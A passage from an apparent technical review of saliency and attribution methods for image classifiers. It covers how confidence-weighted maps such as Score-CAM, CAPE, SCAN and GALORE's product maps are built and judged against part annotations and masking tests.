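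CALM's effect on accuracy depends on the dataset and the training method. When trained with expectation-maximisation, CALM classified 71.8% of the CUB bird photographs correctly, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, it classified 70.4% correctly, compared with 74.5% for the ordinary network. Training CALM by maximising the total probability lowered its accuracy on CUB to 59.6%.

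Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, in *CAPE*, divide the class probability among locations without a second branch. Let $M_{ijc}$ be the score for class $c$ at position $(i,j)$ just before the network averages over positions, and let $\bar{M}_{ij}$ be its average over all classes. The share of the position is

$$P_{ijc} = \frac{e^{M_{ijc}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{M_{ijc'}}} \cdot \frac{e^{\bar{M}_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'j'} e^{\bar{M}_{i'j'}}}$$

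The first factor compares the classes at one position, and the second compares the positions. In the three-region example, the scores have to be three times each region's contribution, because the network averages over three regions. The head has scores of 3, 0 and 0 for the three classes, the body has 6, 6 and 0, and the branch has only zeros. The formula then gives:

| Region | Cardinal's share at the region | Weight of the region | Cardinal map | Tanager map |
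|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Body | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Branch | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Chowdhury and colleagues report that CAPE maps tend to highlight what distinguishes a class, but here the body dominates. The second factor is larger where there is strong evidence for any class, and it outweighs the 0.91 on the head. Subtracting the tanager map leaves 0.04 on the head and nothing elsewhere, which equals the difference between the two class probabilities. Ordinary attribution maps generally cannot be compared this way, because min-max normalisation gives each class its own scale.

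The Cardinal probability in the example also falls from 0.71 to 0.52, so CAPE is a different classifier from the original. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train the new layer to imitate a softened version of the original probabilities, either along with the network or after the network has been trained. Even after this training, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a confidence of 99.3% for a photograph of a frigatebird, while CAPE had 41.3%. Adding the layer to an already trained network lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 74.4%.

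The two layers also disagree on some predictions, so Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE to explain the ordinary classifier. CAPE's advantage is speed, since its map takes one forward pass. They measured about 150 milliseconds for a bird photograph, compared with 15 seconds for Score-CAM.

CAPE's sharp focus can leave out features that similar classes share, such as the torso of a husky and a malamute. The variant μ-CAPE restores them by adding $\bar{M}_{ij}$ to the class score and skipping the softmax. Its map values no longer sum to the class probability.

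### Patches judged on their own

De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, measure local confidence more literally. They train a separate ResNet-18 to predict an attribute of a whole face photograph, such as hair colour, from one 32 × 32 pixel patch and its position in the 128 × 128 pixel photograph. After training, they run the network on patches from 2,041 positions and compute a confidence score for each patch. A pixel's value in the resulting map is the average score of the patches that contain it.

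They consider the largest softmax probability, the gap between the two largest probabilities and the negative entropy, and mainly use the negative entropy. The formula they print for it, $-\sum_i s_i \log s_i$, is the ordinary entropy, which is highest when the classifier is unsure, so a program has to reverse the sign to make confident patches bright. Together, the patches contain as many pixels as about 128 whole photographs, so processing them takes less computation than the same number of passes on whole photographs would.

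Because the network classifies each patch separately, a bird's head and wing can both be bright if each is enough to identify the bird, which may not happen in GALORE's confidence map. But entropy does not depend on which class has the highest probability. A patch classified as Cardinal with probability 0.9 scores the same as one classified as Summer Tanager with probability 0.9, so the map would need a class map beside it to explain a prediction.

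De Coninck and colleagues instead want to find where a dataset contains information about an attribute, so that they can hide it or add noise there and stop a new classifier from relying on it. In one case, some of the women but none of the men in the training photographs had blond hair, and they masked the regions that revealed hair colour. The map shows what a classifier could use, though a particular classifier may not use it.

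### Confidence that varies between samples

Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, multiply Grad-CAM weights by a confidence score in a setting where this can change the map. Their detectors are Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each internal weight instead of a fixed value. Each run draws new values and can give a different prediction. The channel weight is an average over $n$ runs:

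$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} y_{\max}^{(r)} \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_{\max}^{(r)}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $y_{\max}^{(r)}$ is the largest output in run $r$, and $Z$ is the number of grid positions. The rest follows Grad-CAM. With one run, $y_{\max}$ cancels out after normalisation, but with several it makes some runs count more than others.

Suppose one run has a confidence of 0.9 and average gradients of 0.10 for a mouth channel and 0.04 for a cheek channel. Another has a confidence of 0.6 and gradients of 0.04 and 0.11. A plain average gives 0.070 for the mouth and 0.075 for the cheek. Multiplying each gradient by its run's confidence before averaging gives 0.057 and 0.051, so the mouth channel gets the larger weight.

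Weighting by confidence does not necessarily make the most confident runs dominate. If $y_{\max}$ is a softmax probability $p$ and the only classes are real and fake, its gradient already contains the factor $p(1-p)$. Multiplying by $p$ gives $p^2(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 2/3$. For the same gradient of the logit difference, a run with a confidence of 0.99 gets about one fifteenth of the weight of a run with 0.6. The extra confidence factor reduces this imbalance, since without it the fraction would be about one twenty-fourth. When the runs disagree about whether a video is fake, the average also mixes explanations of opposite predictions.

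Kose and colleagues tested 10 and 40 runs, each requiring a forward pass and a backpropagation step. They describe the maps as more diffuse than ordinary ones. Their experiments vary the number of runs and the training settings but not the confidence factor, so they don't show whether the factor helps. They also compute the gradient of the predictive entropy for each pixel, but they display it as a separate uncertainty map and don't multiply it by the attribution map.

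### SCAN's "self-confidence"

The "self-confidence map" in *SCAN* (Lee, Jeong and Jhang, 2026) is a heatmap produced by a second network, the decoder, and does not show the classifier's confidence at each pixel. The method takes activations from a layer of a trained classifier and keeps only those whose gradient for the chosen class is in the top 5%. The decoder learns to reconstruct a blurred version of the input image from these activations. It has four output channels, three for the colours and one for the self-confidence $C_i$ of each pixel.

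One part of the training loss is

$$L_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\alpha C_i + (1 - C_i)\big]\,(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)^2$$

where $Y_i$ is the blurred pixel and $\hat{Y}_i$ its reconstruction. With $\alpha = 4$, an error counts four times as much where the self-confidence is 1 as where it is 0. The decoder could avoid this penalty by setting the self-confidence to 0 everywhere, so another part of the loss pushes the average self-confidence towards $1/(1+\alpha)$, or 0.2. The cheapest solution is to mark the fifth of the image that is easiest to reconstruct.

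Neither part of the loss contains a class probability. The map therefore shows the decoder's confidence in its reconstruction, and the class affects it only through the gradients that select the activations. Training pushes the bright area towards the same average size whether the classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. A region could also be bright because its colours are easy to predict. When Lee and colleagues randomised the class labels, SCAN's score in their main pixel-removal test fell only from 37.3% to 31.7%, which suggests that much of the map does not depend on the class.

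SCAN requires training a decoder for each classifier, but after that it is fast. It took 13.75 milliseconds per image on a ResNet-50V2, compared with about 7 milliseconds for gradient-based methods and 11.8 seconds for RISE.

### What "confidence" means in each method

The same word refers to quite different measurements, with very different costs:

| Method | What the confidence number measures | Runs per image |
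|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | rise in the class output when only a channel's region is visible | 514 (VGG-16) |
| Poly-CAM | rise, fall or both in the class probability | 1,473 to 2,945 (VGG-16) |
| Confidence-induced CAM | tumour confidence in the masked scan, or zero | 1,028 (ResNet-18) |
| RISE | average class probability while a pixel is visible | 4,000 (VGG-16) |
| CALM and CAPE | share of the class probability at a location | 1 |
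| Patch entropy | certainty of a separate classifier about one patch | 2,041 patches |
| Deepfake weighting | largest output of each sampled network | 10 or 40, each with backpropagation |
| SCAN | how easily a decoder reconstructs a pixel | 1, plus backpropagation and the decoder |

Score-CAM, Poly-CAM and RISE fix the class before measuring confidence, so a region that makes the classifier confident in "Summer Tanager" gets little weight in the map for "Cardinal". Patch entropy would give that region a high weight, as would any method that used the highest probability for each masked image regardless of class.

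When confidence is a class probability, calibration also affects the map. In the three-region example, applying temperature scaling with $T = 2$ in the version of Score-CAM that uses probabilities raises the body's brightness relative to the head from 0.56 to 0.75. Min-max normalisation cannot undo this, because the temperature changes the weights by different factors.

Multiplying a class map by a gradient-based confidence map relies on how the score of the complete photograph responds to small changes in the activations. Score-CAM and RISE instead measure how the score responds to large changes, often using mostly dark images unlike any photograph in the training set. Good results for Score-CAM and RISE are therefore not evidence that this multiplication works.

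## Tests against annotated object parts

If a product map is more class-specific than the plain map, it should be brightest on the parts that distinguish the predicted class from others. Testing this requires photographs with annotated parts and a rule for deciding which parts distinguish which classes. Wang and Vasconcelos built such a test for SCOUT because experiments with people are laborious and hard to replicate. In GALORE, they extended it to maps of a single class. They use the annotations only to score the maps.

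### Which parts count as distinguishing

In CUB200, annotators marked 15 parts of each bird as points: the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, and both eyes, legs and wings. Each part also has attributes, such as the colour of the throat. Birds of one class vary, so Wang and Vasconcelos describe part $k$ of class $c$ by a probability distribution $\phi_c^k$ over the possible attributes. The similarity of classes $a$ and $b$ at that part is

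$$\alpha_{a,b}^k = e^{-\left\{\mathrm{KL}(\phi_a^k \| \phi_b^k) + \mathrm{KL}(\phi_b^k \| \phi_a^k)\right\}}$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The similarity is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for very different ones. Suppose one albatross has a white throat in 90% of cases and a black one in 10%. Its similarity to a class with 80% white throats and 20% black ones is 0.92, but its similarity to a class with 10% white and 90% black is only 0.03.

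Wang and Vasconcelos compute this number for every part and every pair of classes. The most similar 20% are the targets for deliberative maps, which should highlight shared parts, and the other 80% are the targets for discriminant maps.

A single-class map explains the predicted class without comparing it to a chosen rival class. Ideally, its targets would be parts whose attributes occur in no other class, but often no such parts exist. Wang and Vasconcelos therefore draw several rival classes at random and count a part as a target only if it distinguishes the predicted class from all of them.

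The second dataset, ADE20K, has more than 1,000 scene categories and outlines of 150 kinds of object, which serve as parts. An object's only attribute is how often it appears in a category. For a discriminant map, the targets are objects that appear in the predicted category but never in the rival one. For example, a river and a bridge distinguish a bridge scene from a promenade deck. These labels are rough because ADE20K has only about 16 images per category. An object that appears in 10% of a category's scenes has a 19% chance of being missing from all 16 images, and would then wrongly count as absent.

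### Precision, recall and overlap

On CUB200, precision is the share of marked parts inside the thresholded region that are targets, and recall is the share of all targets that fall inside the region. If a photograph has ten marked parts, six of them targets, a region containing four parts, three of them targets, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5. A region that covers the whole bird has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.6. Only marked parts count, so a region that also covers half the sky scores no lower on either measure. Comparing whole precision-recall curves avoids relying on one arbitrary threshold.

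ADE20K has outlines instead of points, so Wang and Vasconcelos use the intersection over union, or overlap. This is the area shared by the region and the target objects, divided by the total area they cover together. Under this measure, including the sky in the region lowers the score unless the sky is a target.

Choosing rivals at random makes the test for single-class maps easier than the problem confidence weighting is meant to solve. If the rivals of a cardinal are a gull, a hummingbird and three sparrows, its red belly distinguishes it from all of them, so it counts as a target. Only a rival that shares the red belly, such as the Summer Tanager, would stop it from being a target, and with five rivals drawn from the other 199 classes, the tanager would be among them 2.5% of the time. Wang and Vasconcelos do not state how many rivals they draw, but the number affects how the scores should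 be interpreted because each extra rival can only remove targets.

### What the confidence scores added

Wang and Vasconcelos compared maps without a confidence factor to maps weighted by the largest softmax probability, the certainty score or the easiness score. They conclude that confidence helps with all three kinds of explanation, and that weighted single-class maps highlight more class-specific features. The easiness score was substantially better than the other two in every setting except discriminant maps with a randomly chosen rival, where the classes are easy to tell apart. For deliberative maps, only the easiness score improved on the maps without a confidence factor.

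They present the gains as curves and do not discuss whether the largest softmax probability improved the single-class map. On CUB200, it should not have if both maps explain the same probability, because their product is then the square of the class map, and squaring does not change the precision-recall curve.

Overlap on ADE20K, however, can change when the map is squared and the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a bridge fills 10 grid positions with a value of 0.9 and a riverbank fills 20 with a value of 0.6, and only the bridge is a target. A threshold of 0.5 selects both, for an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. After squaring, the values are 0.81 and 0.36, so the same threshold selects only the bridge and the overlap is 1. Squaring adds no information about the class, and a higher threshold on the original map would select the same region.

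The case for weighting single-class maps by confidence therefore depends mostly on the easiness score, but at least two things besides confidence could explain that score's advantage. The score comes from a second network, so its map adds a second set of learned features. Multiplying the class maps of any two separately trained classifiers might also sharpen the result, because errors that the networks don't share would partly cancel. GALORE doesn't test such a product as a control. Wang and Vasconcelos recognise a related problem when they compare their method with earlier ones, where they switch to the softmax score to keep the model sizes equal.

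The second network may also have learned to highlight the same parts on almost every bird. Seven of the 15 marked points are on the head and neck. If those parts distinguish species more often than the others, a map that always highlights only the head will score better than one that covers the whole bird, regardless of the predicted class.

The overlap test by Williamson and colleagues would detect such a map, because it checks whether the maps of the two leading classes differ. Product maps might do badly on this test because the confidence score is defined for the whole image rather than for each class. Both class maps would be multiplied by the same confidence map, which could make them more alike.

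Wang and Vasconcelos computed deliberative maps only for the 100 test images with the highest difficulty score in each dataset. If the difficulty score came from the same network as the easiness score, they chose the images on which that network had the strongest signal, which may have favoured the easiness score.

### Why SCOUT cannot isolate confidence

In SCOUT, Wang and Vasconcelos compared the plain class map with the full discriminant map for two kinds of simulated user. A beginner picks the rival class at random, while an advanced user picks a similar one. They used the prediction of AlexNet, a smaller and older network, as the advanced user's choice. The discriminant map did better for both users with all three confidence scores, and the gain was larger for advanced users.

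The plain map was at a disadvantage here because it contains no information about which rival the user chose. When confidence is the largest softmax probability, the confidence map only repeats the class map, so the rival's map probably produced the whole gain. The easiness score also did best in this comparison. That difference is SCOUT's only evidence that the choice of confidence map matters, but as before, the use of a second network could explain it.

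SCOUT also compares its method with the feature-matching method of Goyal and colleagues. Each region was one grid position, which covered about 0.5% of the image for VGG-16 and 2% for ResNet-50. The confidence score was the largest softmax probability.

| Network and rival class | Goyal and colleagues: precision, recall | SCOUT: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, random | 0.76, 0.02 | 0.84, 0.05 |
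| VGG-16, similar | 0.56, 0.05 | 0.64, 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, random | 0.77, 0.03 | 0.81, 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, similar | 0.57, 0.12 | 0.60, 0.16 |

For random rivals, someone who pointed at a random part of the bird would have a precision of about 0.8, because 80% of all combinations of a part and a class pair count as targets. SCOUT's 0.84 and 0.81 are barely better than chance, and the earlier method is slightly worse. Similar classes share more parts, so chance precision is lower for advanced users, but Wang and Vasconcelos don't report it.

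They also checked whether the highlighted regions in the two images of a counterfactual explanation contain the same parts. They divided the number of distinguishing parts found in both regions by the number found in either. With VGG-16 and a similar rival class, this ratio was 0.14 for SCOUT and 0.09 for the earlier method. SCOUT had no advantage with ResNet-50. The ratio rose to about 0.5 when the regions covered 10% of the image for VGG-16 or 20% for ResNet-50.

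### Other networks, shifted images and random weights

In GALORE, Wang and Vasconcelos compared attribution functions and networks using only discriminant and deliberative maps. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and SHAP all did slightly better than gradient times activation, but none of the four was consistently best. The choice of network made more difference on CUB200, where regions from ResNet-50 matched the targets much better than those from VGG-16, although the two networks classify about equally well. On ADE20K, the networks did not clearly differ.

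These results may not carry over to the product map. Whether multiplication can change the ranking of places in a single-class map depends on both the attribution function and the score. In a discriminant map, the rival class's map can change the ranking regardless.

Two further checks also covered only discriminant and deliberative maps. In the first, Wang and Vasconcelos moved the test images by 1 to 10 pixels and compared the highlighted regions before and after. The average overlap was almost always above 75%, which they take as evidence that the maps are robust. But with the usual input width of 224 pixels, each of VGG-16's 14 grid columns covers 16 pixels, so even the largest shift was less than one grid position.

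The second check compared trained networks with networks that had random weights. A map that looks the same for both can't explain what the trained network has learned. The trained networks always had better precision-recall curves, with the largest differences for Score-CAM. But a trained network only has to locate the bird to beat a random one on this measure, so passing the check is weak evidence that a map is class-specific.

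### Covering a part is not the same as using it

The attributes in CUB200 describe how people tell birds apart. A network may use other cues, such as feather texture or the branch a species usually sits on. If it uses the branch, a faithful map would highlight the branch and score badly, and a map that wrongly highlighted the beak could score well.

*Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) describes classifiers that distinguished cats from another class mainly by the features of one of the two, which made the other class's features irrelevant to the decision. Attribution maps for the other class still scored well on measures of whether the attribution fell in the right region. A test that removed pixels did not confirm that those regions mattered, and the paper recommends against judging attribution maps by a single measure.

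One remedy is to build the network so that we know which parts of the input can affect each output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, place several images in a grid and give each image its own output layers. The other images cannot influence those layers, so any attribution to them must be wrong. Part annotations cannot prove an attribution wrong in this way, but they can test whether it picks out the differences between similar birds, which a grid of separate images does not test.

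### CALM's test on similar birds

Kim and colleagues built a stricter part test for CALM, the classifier that multiplies a probability for each location by a class probability at that location. They used the attributes of each CUB class to find the parts in which each pair of classes differs, and kept the 191 pairs that differ in at most three of seven parts. They also turned the marked points into areas by assigning each pixel to the nearest part. Because the two classes in each pair are similar, a map that highlights the whole bird scores low.

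For each pair, they subtracted the map of one class from that of the other and measured how well the absolute difference picked out the pixels of the differing parts. The score is the average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve, here in percent. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, was the strongest existing method they tested:

| Method | One part differs | Two parts differ | Three parts differ | Average |
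|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, expectation-maximisation | 30.4 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 34.3 |
| CAM | 24.1 | 28.3 | 32.2 | 29.6 |
| CALM, total probability | 23.6 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| Best gradient method | 16.7 | 21.1 | 23.1 | 21.4 |

The scores rise from left to right at least partly because more pixels are targets when more parts differ. Comparing the two versions of CALM is more informative, because they multiply the same two factors and differ only in training. One does better than CAM and the other worse, so multiplying a class factor by a location factor is not enough to find the distinguishing parts, and what the network learns for each factor matters at least as much. Kim and colleagues score the difference between two maps, so the test doesn't show how class-specific either map is alone.

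Localisation scores need careful interpretation, because the version of CALM that was best at finding distinguishing parts was worse than CAM at finding whole birds. In a test on CUB that rewards covering the entire object, this version, trained with expectation-maximisation, scored 52.5, averaged over three architectures, while CAM scored 61.1. Summing CALM's maps over all 200 classes raised its score to 65.4, because different classes depend on different parts of the body.

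### The sigmoid layer on whole objects

Oh and Noh also use whole objects to test localisation with their second output layer, which gives each class its own sigmoid. They draw a box around the bright region and count it as correct if the predicted class is right and the box overlaps the true one by at least half. On ImageNet, the sigmoid layer raised the share of correct boxes for Grad-CAM from 37.0% to 44.7% on VGG-16, but the share fell by about 0.8 percentage points on ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. For CAM, the share rose by 0.01 points on VGG-16 and by just under 2 points on each of the other two networks.

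Oh and Noh report that the new maps tend to cover the full object and not just its most distinctive part. This is useful for drawing boxes, but a biologist trying to separate a cardinal from a tanager needs a map that highlights the distinctive part. Oh and Noh also use CUB, but only for tests that mask pixels, so their localisation results don't show whether the sigmoid layer makes maps more class-specific.

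### Letting classes compete at each pixel

A more direct alternative to confidence weighting is to multiply a class map by a comparison with other classes. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that maps are unspecific mainly because most methods explain logits. Their remedy works with existing attribution functions. The first version of the paper, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), sets it out in three steps. A program first computes a map $H_c$ for each class $c$ in a chosen set $K$. At every pixel it then applies a softmax across the classes:

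$$M_c(i,j) = \frac{e^{H_c(i,j)/t}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{H_k(i,j)/t}}, \qquad t = 0.1$$

Finally, it multiplies $H_c$ by $M_c$ and sets the result to zero except where $M_c$ is at least slightly above $1/|K|$, the value it would have if all classes were equal. Because the temperature $t$ is small, even small differences between maps strongly affect the softmax.

In the earlier invented example, the Cardinal and Summer Tanager maps have values of 0.75 and 0.30 on the head, 1 and 1 on the body, and 0.25 and 0.20 on the branch. The softmax gives Cardinal 0.99 of the head, 0.50 of the body and 0.62 of the branch. The final Cardinal map is therefore 0.74 on the head, 0 on the body and 0.16 on the branch. Like the product map, it is a class map multiplied by a second map, but here the second map compares the classes directly and needs no confidence score. It can also keep a feature shared by two similar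 classes if the set contains other classes that lack it.

Walter and colleagues tested the method on 12,500 grids of four ImageNet images each. They measured how much of the attribution for a class fell on the image of that class, which would be 0.25 for a map that spread it evenly:

| Attribution function | ResNet-50: before, after | Vision transformer: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72, 0.91 | 0.40, 0.43 |
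| Guided backpropagation | 0.35, 0.89 | 0.27, 0.54 |
| Input times gradient | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.33, 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.36, 0.50 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that passes only positive values backwards, and a vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the version for the 2026 ICML conference, covers tests on 18 attribution methods and 7 architectures and reports improvements of up to a factor of two.

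The grids made the task easier than ordinary use, because the competing classes in the first version were exactly the four classes in the picture. On MS-COCO, which contains everyday photographs with several objects each, the share of attribution on the right object rose by only 0.04 on average for ResNet-50, and from 0.15 to 0.18 for Grad-CAM. Telling a zebra from a bison in another corner of the picture is also a different task from telling two red birds apart. Walter and colleagues show pairs such as a cougar and a lynx as examples, but their localisation scores use whole images and objects, not the parts that distinguish similar classes.

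Their random-weight check addresses what the map depends on more directly than GALORE's does. They replaced the trained weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and measured how similar the maps stayed to the originals. The maps of all five attribution functions changed more with class competition than without it, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. Part of that change may come from the small temperature, which magnifies any difference between class maps, including differences caused by noise.

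## Tests that hide or reveal the highlighted pixels

To test whether the classifier relied on the highlighted pixels, which part annotations cannot show, researchers also alter the image according to the map and run the classifier again. If the map is faithful, hiding the highlighted pixels should sharply lower the class probability, and showing only those pixels should preserve it.

### Four measures

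Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) defined two common measures in *Grad-CAM++*, which introduces a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradient separately at each position. They multiply the image by the map, so that places with low values turn dark. Let $Y$ be the class probability on the full image and $O$ the probability on the masked one. The average drop is the mean over all images of

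$$\frac{\max(0,\, Y - O)}{Y} \times 100$$

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. The increase in confidence is the share of images on which the probability rises, so a rise on 3 of 20 images gives 15%. A good map has a low average drop and a high increase in confidence.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion tests along with RISE. Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a low score is good because the probability should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

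The earlier three-region example can be scored on both tests if the head, body and branch are equally large. The Cardinal probability is 0.71 with everything visible, 0.58 with only the head, 0.47 with only the body and 0.33 with neither. For a map that ranks the head first and the body second, the deletion curve runs through 0.71, 0.47, 0.33 and 0.33, and its area is 0.44. The insertion curve runs through 0.33, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.71, and its area is 0.60. A map that ranks the body first does worse on both tests, with a deletion area of 0.48 and an insertion area of 0.56.

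Deletion and insertion depend only on the ranking of the pixels, while the other two measures also depend on how bright the pixels are. If the product map is just the class map squared, its deletion and insertion scores must therefore equal those of the class map, apart from interpolation effects, but its average drop can change. In the example, the map of the Cardinal probability is 1 on the head and 0.24 on the body. If each region's contribution to the logits shrinks in proportion to its brightness, masking the image with this map causes a drop of 11%. Squaring the map dims the body to 0.06 and raises the drop to 16%.

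Wang and Vasconcelos do not report any of the four measures for the product map in either SCOUT or GALORE. The available evidence is therefore indirect and comes mainly from Score-CAM and Poly-CAM, which weight channels by the classifier's response to masked images.

### Score-CAM and Poly-CAM against Grad-CAM

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. For the average drop and the increase in confidence, they blacked out half of the pixels in each photograph. Score-CAM did better on all four measures:

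| Measure | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 47.8% | 31.5% |
| Increase in confidence (higher is better) | 19.6% | 30.6% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.386 |

Englebert and colleagues repeated the deletion and insertion tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, but replaced the removed pixels with a blurred copy of the image instead of a flat colour. Score-CAM's advantage disappeared. With VGG-16, it scored 0.59 on insertion and 0.19 on deletion, against 0.58 and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, both methods scored 0.65 on insertion and 0.31 on deletion.

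The version of Poly-CAM that combines the rise and the fall in probability did better than both, with 0.61 and 0.15 on VGG-16 and 0.67 and 0.28 on ResNet-50. But Poly-CAM also adds detail from early layers. Zoom-CAM, which combines layers using gradients instead of masked images, did about as well on VGG-16, with 0.60 and 0.14. Much of Poly-CAM's gain may therefore come from its higher resolution rather than its confidence weights.

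Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six networks. Score-CAM had the lower average drop on every network, for example 8.6% against 33.0% on ResNet-50. But its maps on ResNet-50 were almost twice as bright overall, at 42% of the maximum against 22%, so they left more of the photograph visible.

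Newer results are mixed. *Cluster-CAM* (2023), which introduces a method that groups similar channels to save computation, reports an average drop of 12.2% for Score-CAM and 17.9% for Grad-CAM. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, also found a lower drop for Score-CAM on ResNet-50, but Grad-CAM did slightly better on insertion and deletion. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) combines Grad-CAM maps from all layers and reports better results than either method on everyday photographs, though it had difficulty with insertion and deletion on medical images of polyps. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes Score-CAM as more faithful than most other methods, a stronger claim than the insertion and deletion results support.

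Scores are not comparable between studies. For Grad-CAM with VGG-16 on ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report an average drop of 46.6%, Wang and colleagues 47.8%, Poppi and colleagues 66.4%, and Zhang and colleagues 14.2%. Differences in how the studies masked the images can easily outweigh differences between attribution methods.

### The circularity objection

The average drop metric gives a map a better score if the class probability stays high when only the map's bright region is visible. Score-CAM sets its channel weights using nearly the same measurement, the classifier's confidence on masked images. This gives it an advantage on the metric over Grad-CAM, which never runs the classifier on a masked image.

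For each image, Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that maximise the class logit when the resulting map masks the image. On ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues report an average drop of only 1.5% and an increase in confidence on 92.8% of images, compared with 12.2% and 44.4% for Grad-CAM. Opti-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on insertion (62.0% against 66.3%) and deletion (19.7% against 14.7%), which it does not optimise. With VGG-16, it was again worse on insertion but slightly better on deletion. Its large advantage did not carry over to these tests, which suggests that a low average drop does not show that a map has found what the classifier uses.

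A map can score almost perfectly without explaining anything. Poppi and colleagues built "Fake-CAM", a map that is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top left corner, so masking a photograph with it changes almost nothing. Its average drop was 0.15% on VGG-16 and 0.38% on ResNet-50, and the probability rose on 45.5% and 47.5% of images, which beat every real method they tested on those networks. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion (32.9 against 11.1, where lower is better) but better on insertion (35.7 against 19.6, where higher is better).

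To fix this, they combine the average drop with two other quantities: the total brightness of the map, and how similar the map remains when recomputed on the masked image. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any component is very bad, so Fake-CAM scores almost zero. By this score, Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM on four networks and lost on two, ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101.

Zhang and colleagues instead add a measure called average gain, which records how much the probability rises, not just how often. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM scores only 1.6, while Opti-CAM scores 68.8. The evaluation is still circular, though, because Opti-CAM maximises something close to the probability on the masked image.

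### Grading a probability map by the probability

The same problem arises without masked images if a map explains the very output that the test measures. Eriksson and colleagues encountered it when they reproduced the work on softmax contrast, which explains a class's probability instead of its logit. They used bird photographs from CUB200 for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For each Grad-CAM map, they kept only the places with positive values, or only those with negative values, and blurred the rest. They then measured the relative probability of a class, which compares it only with the other of the top two:

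| Class and places kept | Full image | Logit map | Probability map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second class, positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Top class, negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping the positive places should raise the value, and keeping the negative ones should lower it. The probability map did better in every row, although both methods changed the same number of pixels. With the logit map, keeping only the places marked as counting against the second class raised that class's relative probability from 0.288 to 0.402.

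Eriksson and colleagues nevertheless consider the result very much expected. All the results are measured by class probability, so it seems obvious to them that a map of the probability will beat a map of the logit.

The three-region example confirms that the choice of output can change which map wins the deletion test. The test favours the map that ranks the head first when it measures the Cardinal probability, but the map that ranks the body first when it measures the Cardinal logit. The logit curve for the head-first map runs through 3, 2, 0 and 0, for an area of 1.17, while the curve for the body-first map runs through 3, 1, 0 and 0, for a smaller area of 0.83. Each map is faithful to a different output, and neither result shows that one map is better in general.

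A product map that combines a logit map with a confidence map of the largest softmax probability could gain an advantage over the plain logit map in the same way. The advantage would also depend on the images. When Eriksson and colleagues used only photographs whose second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive places gave similar results for the logit map (0.981) and the probability map (0.979), but the results for the negative places still differed (0.442 and 0.351).

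### What defenders of masking tests reply

Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed their measures because the alternatives are worse. People's judgements and boxes drawn around objects need not match what drove the network's decision. Petsiuk and colleagues likewise argue that measures that depend on people can't establish whether an explanation shows the true cause of a prediction. If a faithful map is one whose bright pixels change the output, then a method should measure those changes directly, and its good scores are no reason for suspicion.

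The bounding-box study by Zhang and colleagues supports the criticism of localisation. They masked ImageNet photographs and measured how much VGG-16's class probability dropped. It dropped by 67.2% on average when only the inside of the object's bounding box was visible, and by 44.0% when only the surroundings were visible. The classifier clearly uses context, so a map that marks the object perfectly can still explain the prediction poorly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that localisation and the interpretability of a classifier are not necessarily aligned. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because a photograph with a large black rectangle is unlike anything in the training set.

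A classifier trained on whole photographs may respond to a mostly black image in ways that have little to do with its original prediction. If a method and its test both use such images, the same errors can affect both, and the test can appear to confirm the method. The results of Englebert and colleagues are consistent with this, since Score-CAM masks images by darkening them and had no advantage when the test used blur. But the two studies may also have differed in other ways, so the switch from darkening to blur is not the only possible explanation.

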